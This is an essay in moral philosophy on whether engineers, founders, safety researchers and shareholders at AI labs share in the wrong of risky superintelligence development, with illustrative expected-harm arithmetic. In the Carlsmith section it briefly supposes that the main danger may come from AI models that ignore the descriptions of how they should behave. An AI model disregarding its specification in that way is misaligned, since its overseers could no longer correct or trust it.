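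This idea separates kinds of AI work if we extend it from harms to risks. Building a program that reads X-rays doesn't require endangering humanity. Building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is different for now because, according to Carlsmith, nobody has an adequate plan for doing it safely. If researchers found one, the danger would become less essential to the work, and joining a careful lab would be easier to defend.

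### Is AI development a shared wrong?

The Dresden airmen meant to bomb Dresden, but hardly anyone at an AI lab wants a catastrophe. The staff share the aim of building very powerful AI. Kutz's principle still applies to them, because he holds people accountable for the unintended results of what they do together. Without a shared intent to harm, though, any wrong they share must be recklessness.

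Suppose four friends race a lorry through a crowded market for a bet. One steers, one navigates and two keep watch. They wrong the people they endanger, even if they don't mean to hit anybody and nobody is hit. If three lorries race through the market at once, each crew is reckless, even if the other two lorries would have made the market just as dangerous. Similarly, a lab that imposes an unjustified risk does wrong whether or not the catastrophe happens, and its staff can share in that wrong even if a rival would have created the same danger.

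Each lab is responsible for its own wrong, because rival labs compete rather than carry out a shared plan. Some of a lab's staff may think the risk is negligible or that their lab reduces it. On Lepora and Goodin's account, we then have to ask what these staff should have known, and few people at a leading lab can say they never heard the warnings.

A ban on contributing to recklessness would also need limits. Kutz notes that almost anything can count as assistance, which he considers an important reason not to extend accomplice liability to people who are merely reckless about helping a crime. Otherwise, an electrician who wires a data centre might be an accomplice to whatever the lab does there. It seems reasonable to limit the moral charge to people who know what the project is and do work designed to advance it.

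### Founders, engineers, safety researchers and shareholders

Founders have the least excuse, because they choose the goal, recruit people to pursue it and decide how much risk to take. Lepora and Goodin consider helping to plan a wrong worse than merely contributing to it.

A capabilities engineer is closest to the Dresden airmen, because making the system more powerful is both her job and the shared goal. If she would vote to slow the work down, she resembles the airman who opposed the raid, though she can usually leave without a penalty like the dishonourable discharge he risked.

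Safety researchers are harder to classify. One who finds dangerous flaws and gets them fixed is like the swimmer in the canal, who enters the water only to save someone. But one who signs a weak safety report so that a launch can go ahead is like the American government lawyers who wrote opinions defending abusive interrogations after 2001. Kutz thinks much of the abuse would probably have happened without those lawyers, but that they are morally tainted because they tried to give it legal cover.

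People with good intentions can still be complicit in a harmful enterprise. Katz imagines an agency that gives money for the arts to a government engaged in ethnic cleansing. The money goes only to artists, yet Katz thinks the agency is complicit, perhaps because its support makes the government look more legitimate. Respected safety researchers may likewise make a reckless lab look more legitimate. In that case, whether they should join depends on how much danger their work removes and whether they can say publicly what they think of the lab.

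A passive shareholder does no work for the lab. Katz argues that Carla doesn't join the store's project, because she wants a dress, not the store's profits. The shareholder does want the profits, so he is more involved in the project than a customer, but much less than the engineer. The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah suggests that people who own shares in a wicked system may feel tainted by it even if selling would have little or no effect. He thinks this feeling makes sense only as a conflict between their moral identity and what they choose to be associated with. An investor can resolve that conflict by selling.

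### Carlsmith's decision

In November 2025, Carlsmith explained why he was leaving the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that AI will destroy humanity's entire future, and that Anthropic might play an important part in this. He also thought that no private company should be able to impose such a risk, and that the medical and economic benefits of superintelligence don't currently justify it. He wrote that everyone who chooses to work at Anthropic should face these facts directly.

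He didn't claim his own part would be negligible. He argued that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because it can study dangerous models, share the evidence and support regulation, though he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought joining could be right even if the company does more harm than good. By default, he wrote, a recruit should expect to be "an additional multiplier/strengthener of whatever vector that institution represents", but what she herself works on can outweigh that effect.

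Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a lab adds 1 percentage point to the risk of extinction, and a recruit makes everything it does one ten-thousandth more effective. She adds a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, or 8,200 expected deaths. To do good overall, her own work has to reduce the risk by more than that. Carlsmith acknowledged that helping to write the description of how Claude should behave might do little about the main danger, which could come from models that ignore such descriptions.

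Even if joining does more good than harm, it may still be wrong for another reason. Carlsmith accepted that this was a further question and answered it mostly by intuition, saying that people he knows at AI companies, such as Hubinger, seem to be acting rightly. He mostly relied on his other writing to address how his choice relates to similar choices by other people. These are weak grounds for joining a company that he thinks may help to end humanity. He did take some care over how he joined, arranging to write freely about AI outside his work there, planning to stay able to afford to leave, and saying publicly how far he endorsed the company.

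One reader told Carlsmith that the post "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and that his counterarguments were much weaker than the case against joining. The reader also thought he had ignored an obvious alternative, working against the company by campaigning for an international treaty. Another reader replied that Carlsmith weighed the arguments differently, and was inclined to agree with him. The criticism was partly unfair, because Carlsmith did discuss efforts to restrain AI from outside the labs, and argued that people inside can support them too. But he chose not to explain why this job was better than the other things he could do, so readers can't tell whether joining was his best option. Others asked why he would accept shares in a company whose safety he might have to judge. He replied that he would accept the conflict of interest for now, partly because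 of what he could donate.

Another Anthropic employee works on capabilities and believes that this reduces the risk of extinction overall, but sees about a 25 per cent chance that it is a terrible, immensely harmful mistake. At those odds, the work does good in expectation only if the harm in the bad case is less than three times the benefit in the good case. A critic argued that people who help to build a doomsday machine bear some responsibility even if they didn't know what it was. The employee agreed that many lab workers might be guilty of something like negligence, but thought most people would fail in the same way. The critic answered that most people don't take jobs with so much power over others. An employee who sees a one in four chance of a terrible mistake can't plead ignorance, and has to explain why it is acceptable to take that chance with the lives of people who never agreed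 to it.

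## "What if everyone did that?"

An engineer who calls her part negligible may be asked the old question, "What if everyone did that?", which people also ask those who drop litter or don't bother to vote. *What would happen if everybody acted like me*, an article in a philosophy journal, considers a man who refuses to enlist in wartime and judges his refusal only by its own effects. It suggests that almost everyone, including opponents of the war, would reject his reasoning because of what would happen if most people took the same attitude, even though nobody had reason to think they would.

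"What if everyone did that?" is a puzzling answer to the excuse. If the engineer's 9,999 colleagues will stay whatever she does, it is not obvious why she should care what would happen if they all left.

### Four versions of the question

Immanuel Kant held that we should act only on maxims, the principles behind our acts, that we could will to be universal laws. The engineer's maxim might be "I will do well-paid work on a dangerous project whenever my own part is negligible". Everyone could act on this without contradiction, since each part would still be small. But the project would then have all the staff it needed, and someone who would vote to slow it down can't rationally want that. A colleague who thinks the project is worth the danger could will the maxim, so Kant's test rules it out only for people who share the engineer's fears.

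The philosopher Marcus Singer (not Peter Singer) asked about consequences instead of what people could will. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* describes his generalization argument, which holds that nobody ought to do something if it would be disastrous or undesirable for everyone to do it. It would be disastrous if everyone whose part is negligible did dangerous work, so nobody ought to, including people who don't mind the danger. His argument goes further than the principle that whatever is right for one person is right for anyone in similar circumstances. The engineer can accept that principle, because she is happy for every other negligible contributor to use her excuse.

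Rule consequentialists judge an act by whether the rules with the best consequences would allow it. On Brad Hooker's version, an act is wrong if it breaks the code of rules that would have the best expected results if the overwhelming majority of each new generation internalized it. He includes the burdens of teaching the code and gives some priority to the worst off. A code that let people join reckless projects whenever their own part was small would let everybody join, so the best code would presumably forbid joining even in a small role.

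The fourth version appeals to fairness. Nefsky discusses Garrett Cullity's view that when a group ought to do something and some members are already doing it, it is unfair to leave the work to them. Suppose 2,000 of the engineer's colleagues give up their salaries to slow a reckless lab. If she stays and takes one of their promotions, she is free riding, because she benefits from any safety they achieve and keeps her pay.

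But this doesn't help with the first person to leave. Cullity accepts that until somebody starts, nobody takes advantage of anyone by holding back. Nefsky adds that a useless effort can hardly be someone's fair share. In her example, a group has to push a car up a hill, and one man is only as strong as a two-year-old. His pushing wouldn't move the car any faster or make the work easier for the others, so it is hard to see why fairness would require him to push.

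### What counts as "that"?

The other three versions depend on how we describe the act. *Maxims and Morally Relevant Descriptions* (2010) quotes Parfit's example of a thief whose victim is wearing white, eating strawberries and finishing Spinoza's *Ethics*. The thief could will that everyone act on the maxim of stealing in exactly those circumstances, because hardly anyone will ever be in them. An engineer could likewise will that everyone act on her maxim if she described her job as tuning the data pipeline in Building 4 on Tuesdays.

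We can ignore the strawberries and Building 4 because they are morally irrelevant, but some relevant details also change the answer. If every engineer quit, the risk would fall. If only the careful ones quit, the labs might replace them with people who worry less, and the risk might rise. We can therefore describe a careful engineer who keeps her job in two ways, both true and both based on relevant details. She is working on dangerous AI, which would be disastrous if everyone did it. She is also keeping a careful person inside a dangerous lab, which might be a good thing for everyone like her to do.

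The test also rules out harmless acts when they are described broadly. Humanity would die out if nobody had children, but people who remain childless do nothing wrong. Pogge (2011) replies, following Scanlon, that we should universalize the permission that someone claims, not the act. We can will that everyone be permitted to remain childless, because enough people will choose to have children anyway. The engineer can't will that everyone be permitted to do dangerous work when their own part is small, because plenty of capable people want those jobs and would use the permission.

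In 1965 the philosopher David Lyons made a more radical objection. He argued that if we describe an act in enough detail to include everything that affects its consequences, asking what would happen if everyone did it gives the same verdict as looking at the act alone. For example, if everyone cut across a lawn, the grass would die. But a man who crosses it when hardly anyone else does can describe his act as "crossing when the grass will recover", and the lawn would be fine if everyone did only that. The engineer can likewise describe her act as "staying at a lab that has more than enough staff without me". No single act of that kind makes a difference, so the generalization argument no longer condemns hers.

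Lyons's argument works only if other people's conduct belongs in the description of the act. Suppose all 10,000 engineers stay, and each points to the other 9,999. Each takes the others' choices as fixed, although the others are choosing for the same reason. Someone who asks "what if everyone did that?" wants to treat all 10,000 choices as open, and can reasonably refuse to include them in the description. She then needs another way to excuse the man on the lawn. She could say that the grass is in no danger as things are, whereas the engineers are doing harm together.

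### When other people break the rule

A rule can be excellent if everyone follows it but terrible if only some people do. Parfit discusses this problem in *On What Matters* as the Ideal World Objection. *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (II)* (2012), a blog post on a draft of the book, gives the example of "never use violence", which would clearly have failed in the 1930s. A careful lab might say that "never build dangerous AI" has the same problem.

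If we repair the maxim by adding a condition about what other people do, Kant's test permits too much. For example, we could will "never use violence, but if anyone else does, retaliate without limit" as a universal law, because if everyone acted on it, nobody would strike first and there would be nothing to retaliate against. In the real world it would be horrific. The maxim "don't build dangerous AI, but if too few others hold back, build it as fast as you can" passes in the same way, because nobody would build anything dangerous if everyone followed it. But since some developers won't hold back, it permits everyone else to race.

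In the draft, Parfit's solution was to test a maxim at every level of support. However many people would follow it, we must be able to will that they do so rather than that nobody does. The racing maxim fails this test because if three labs out of five followed it while the other two built regardless, all five would race, which is worse than if the three had gone slowly. "Always refuse dangerous work" may also fail, since the labs might become more reckless if only a few hundred careful engineers followed it. A better candidate is "leave if enough others will leave with me, and otherwise do what I can to reduce the danger".

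According to *Parfit and Kant on Moral Dilemmas (III)* (2012), the published book moves from the question "what if everyone did that?" to "what if everyone thought this way?" This brings Kant close to Hooker. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) says that Kant's formula succeeds after two revisions, but only because it then supports rule consequentialism.

Rule consequentialists also struggle to account for people who ignore the rules. Hooker judges a code by supposing that 90 per cent of people accept it, because if everyone did, there would be no wrongdoers and no use for rules about stopping them. Critics call the figure arbitrary. Michael Ridge would instead average a code's results over every possible level of acceptance, while Holly Smith would judge each code at the level where it does best.

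The choice can decide what an engineer should do. Suppose that a code of refusing dangerous work lowers the risk of catastrophe by 8 percentage points if at least 80 per cent of people accept it, but raises the risk by 1 point if fewer do. A code of staying and making the work safer lowers the risk by 2 points at any level. Hooker's 90 per cent favours refusing, by 8 points to 2, and so does Smith's method. But Ridge's average for refusing is

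0.2 × 8 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 points,

so on his method she should stay. Dale Miller would avoid percentages altogether by choosing the code that it would be best to teach everyone. We would still have to predict how many engineers would act on what they had learned.

### Joining whoever is willing

Suppose two engineers run a lab's safety work. If both resign, the lab has to delay its next model, which is the best result. If both stay, they catch some of the dangers, which is second best. If only one resigns, the lab carries on with half the protection, which is the worst result.

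If both stay, someone who judges each act by its consequences has to approve of both choices, because neither engineer could have improved matters by leaving on her own, even though they could have done better together. A rule telling each engineer to do her part in the best plan for both has the opposite fault, because it would have her resign even if she knew the other was staying.

*Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (Regan, 1980) offers a theory meant to avoid both faults. Regan proposes that each person first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best results, then do her part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside it will behave. If both engineers are willing, they should both resign, but if only one is, she should stay and catch what she can.

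It is hard to say who counts as willing, because each engineer may be willing only if the other is. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea as circular or self-contradictory, and Regan spends two difficult chapters answering him. Parfit (1988) notes in *What We Together Do* that Regan still can't fully explain how people manage to cooperate.

Parfit thought the theory was unnecessary. He suggested saying that each engineer who stays acts rightly, given what the other does, but that they act wrongly together, just as people who are each weak may be strong together. And if both know that both want the best result, each can usually expect the other to aim for it. That seems right for two colleagues who each know what the other wants, but it is much less helpful to 10,000 engineers who don't know which of the others are worried. Regan's instruction to find out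 is more useful to them.

### Deciding for everyone who thinks alike

People who can't consult each other might still coordinate by reasoning in the same way. *Act Consequentialism Without Free Rides* builds a theory on this idea. Under standard decision theories, an agent considers either what her act causes or what it is evidence for. Under the paper's theory, she considers "algorithmic dependencies", which are roughly the links between the results of different people's decision procedures. For example, two calculators of the same model give the same answer to the same sum, although neither affects the other. If thousands of engineers weigh the same facts in the same way, each can decide as if she were choosing for all of them.

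Carlsmith doubts that asking "What if everyone did that?" requires Anthropic to drop out of the AI race. He considers the view that the race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by racing whatever the others do, but all would do better if all stopped. A developer might then follow the policy it wants everyone to follow. Carlsmith replies that some developers say they will "charge ahead regardless". Their choices don't depend on the kind of reasoning a careful lab uses, so the lab can't decide as if it were choosing for them.

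Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president, goes further. In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he agreed that for problems like littering, it makes sense to ask what would happen if everyone like you did the same. But he denied that the AI race is a coordination problem, because too many people in it don't want to slow down. Some don't believe in the risks, and others may be willing to take them. He expected that if everyone who thinks roughly as he does stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off overall.

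These are good objections to reasoning as if one were choosing for everyone. But an engineer can treat the committed racers' behaviour as fixed and still ask what would happen if everyone who reasons as she does left. Karnofsky asks this, and his answer depends on how much their leaving would slow the field and how much it would reduce safety.

### Have AI workers acted together?

AI workers have shown that they can act together quickly. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Sam Altman, and he was back within days. But they were defending their company and had another employer ready to hire them, so this is weak evidence about whether they would give up their jobs to slow AI down.

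The examples from 2025 and 2026 are closer to the engineer's case, but the participants gave up less. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that about 300 of Google DeepMind's London staff were seeking to join a union, partly to challenge sales of its AI to defence groups. That summer OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for signs of misalignment and published the results. The July 2026 letter from more than 1,300 lab employees didn't commit anyone to leaving.

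The letter shows that worried staff at rival labs will support each other in public, as Regan's approach requires. It is weaker evidence of correlated choice, because people often sign letters after colleagues ask them to, and an expected-harm calculation can already include that ordinary influence. Coxon's resignation two months later suggests that the correlation is weak, because others with similar fears chose differently. Hubinger and Marks stayed with the same employer, and Carlsmith had chosen to join.

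We can roughly estimate the "slight" slowing Karnofsky describes. Suppose all 1,300 signatories were researchers, in a field of 10,000. If they left and nobody replaced them, the field would lose 13 per cent of its researchers. In the model in which discoveries grow with the square root of labour, the pace would fall to √0.87, or 93 per cent of what it was, so two years of progress would take about seven and a half weeks longer. That delay is small, as Karnofsky says, but if a year's delay lowers the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point, as in the earlier example, seven and a half weeks would lower it by about 0.14 points and save nearly 12 million expected lives. The 1,300 should therefore leave unless they can lower the risk by more than that from inside.

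Karnofsky also spoke before OpenAI and Anthropic began proposing joint limits in the autumn of 2026. Those proposals suggest that at least two leading developers would slow down under the right agreement, so part of the race may be a coordination problem after all. They don't show that the other developers would join.

### The first of 3,000 resignations

Suppose a lab employs 10,000 people and can keep to its schedule until 3,000 of them leave. At that point its next model slips by a year, which saves 82 million expected lives. Nobody has left yet, and one engineer is sure that if she simply resigns, nobody will follow her and nothing will change.

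| View | What she should do |
|---|---|
| Expected harm | She may stay, but should organise colleagues if that has a reasonable chance of working |
| Kant's test | Not stay on the ground that her part is negligible, though she might stay for a better reason |
| Marcus Singer's argument | Leave, if "everyone" means the whole staff; the answer is unclear if it means only the careful ones |
| Rule consequentialism | Leave, if the best code is to refuse such work; stay if it is to make the work safer |
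| Fairness | Nothing yet, but she may owe her part once others start to leave |
| Regan's theory | Find out who is willing, leave with them if there are at least 3,000, and otherwise do the best that the group can |
| Correlated choice | Leave, if her decision goes with those of enough colleagues to make 3,000 likely |

The strength of the argument from correlated choice depends on how close the number of people leaving is likely to be to 3,000. Suppose 5,000 colleagues share her worries, and she thinks that any proportion of them, from none to all, is equally likely to leave. The threshold is then about 60 per cent of them. If deciding to leave should raise her estimate of the proportion by one percentage point, the chance of reaching the threshold rises from about 40 to 41 per cent, which is worth 820,000 expected lives. But if she is sure that fewer than half of them will leave, the same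 correlation is worth nothing, much as a single purchase is when Richard's sales are far from 18,000. Someone who counts only what her act causes would say that even the first case gives her no reason to resign, because her decision would be evidence that her colleagues will leave but wouldn't make any of them do so.

She can avoid much of this dispute by circulating a pledge to resign that takes effect only if 3,000 people sign it. If too few sign, everyone keeps their job, although the organisers may annoy their employer. If her effort raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000, it saves 820 lives in expectation, and she doesn't have to assume that anyone else thinks as she does.
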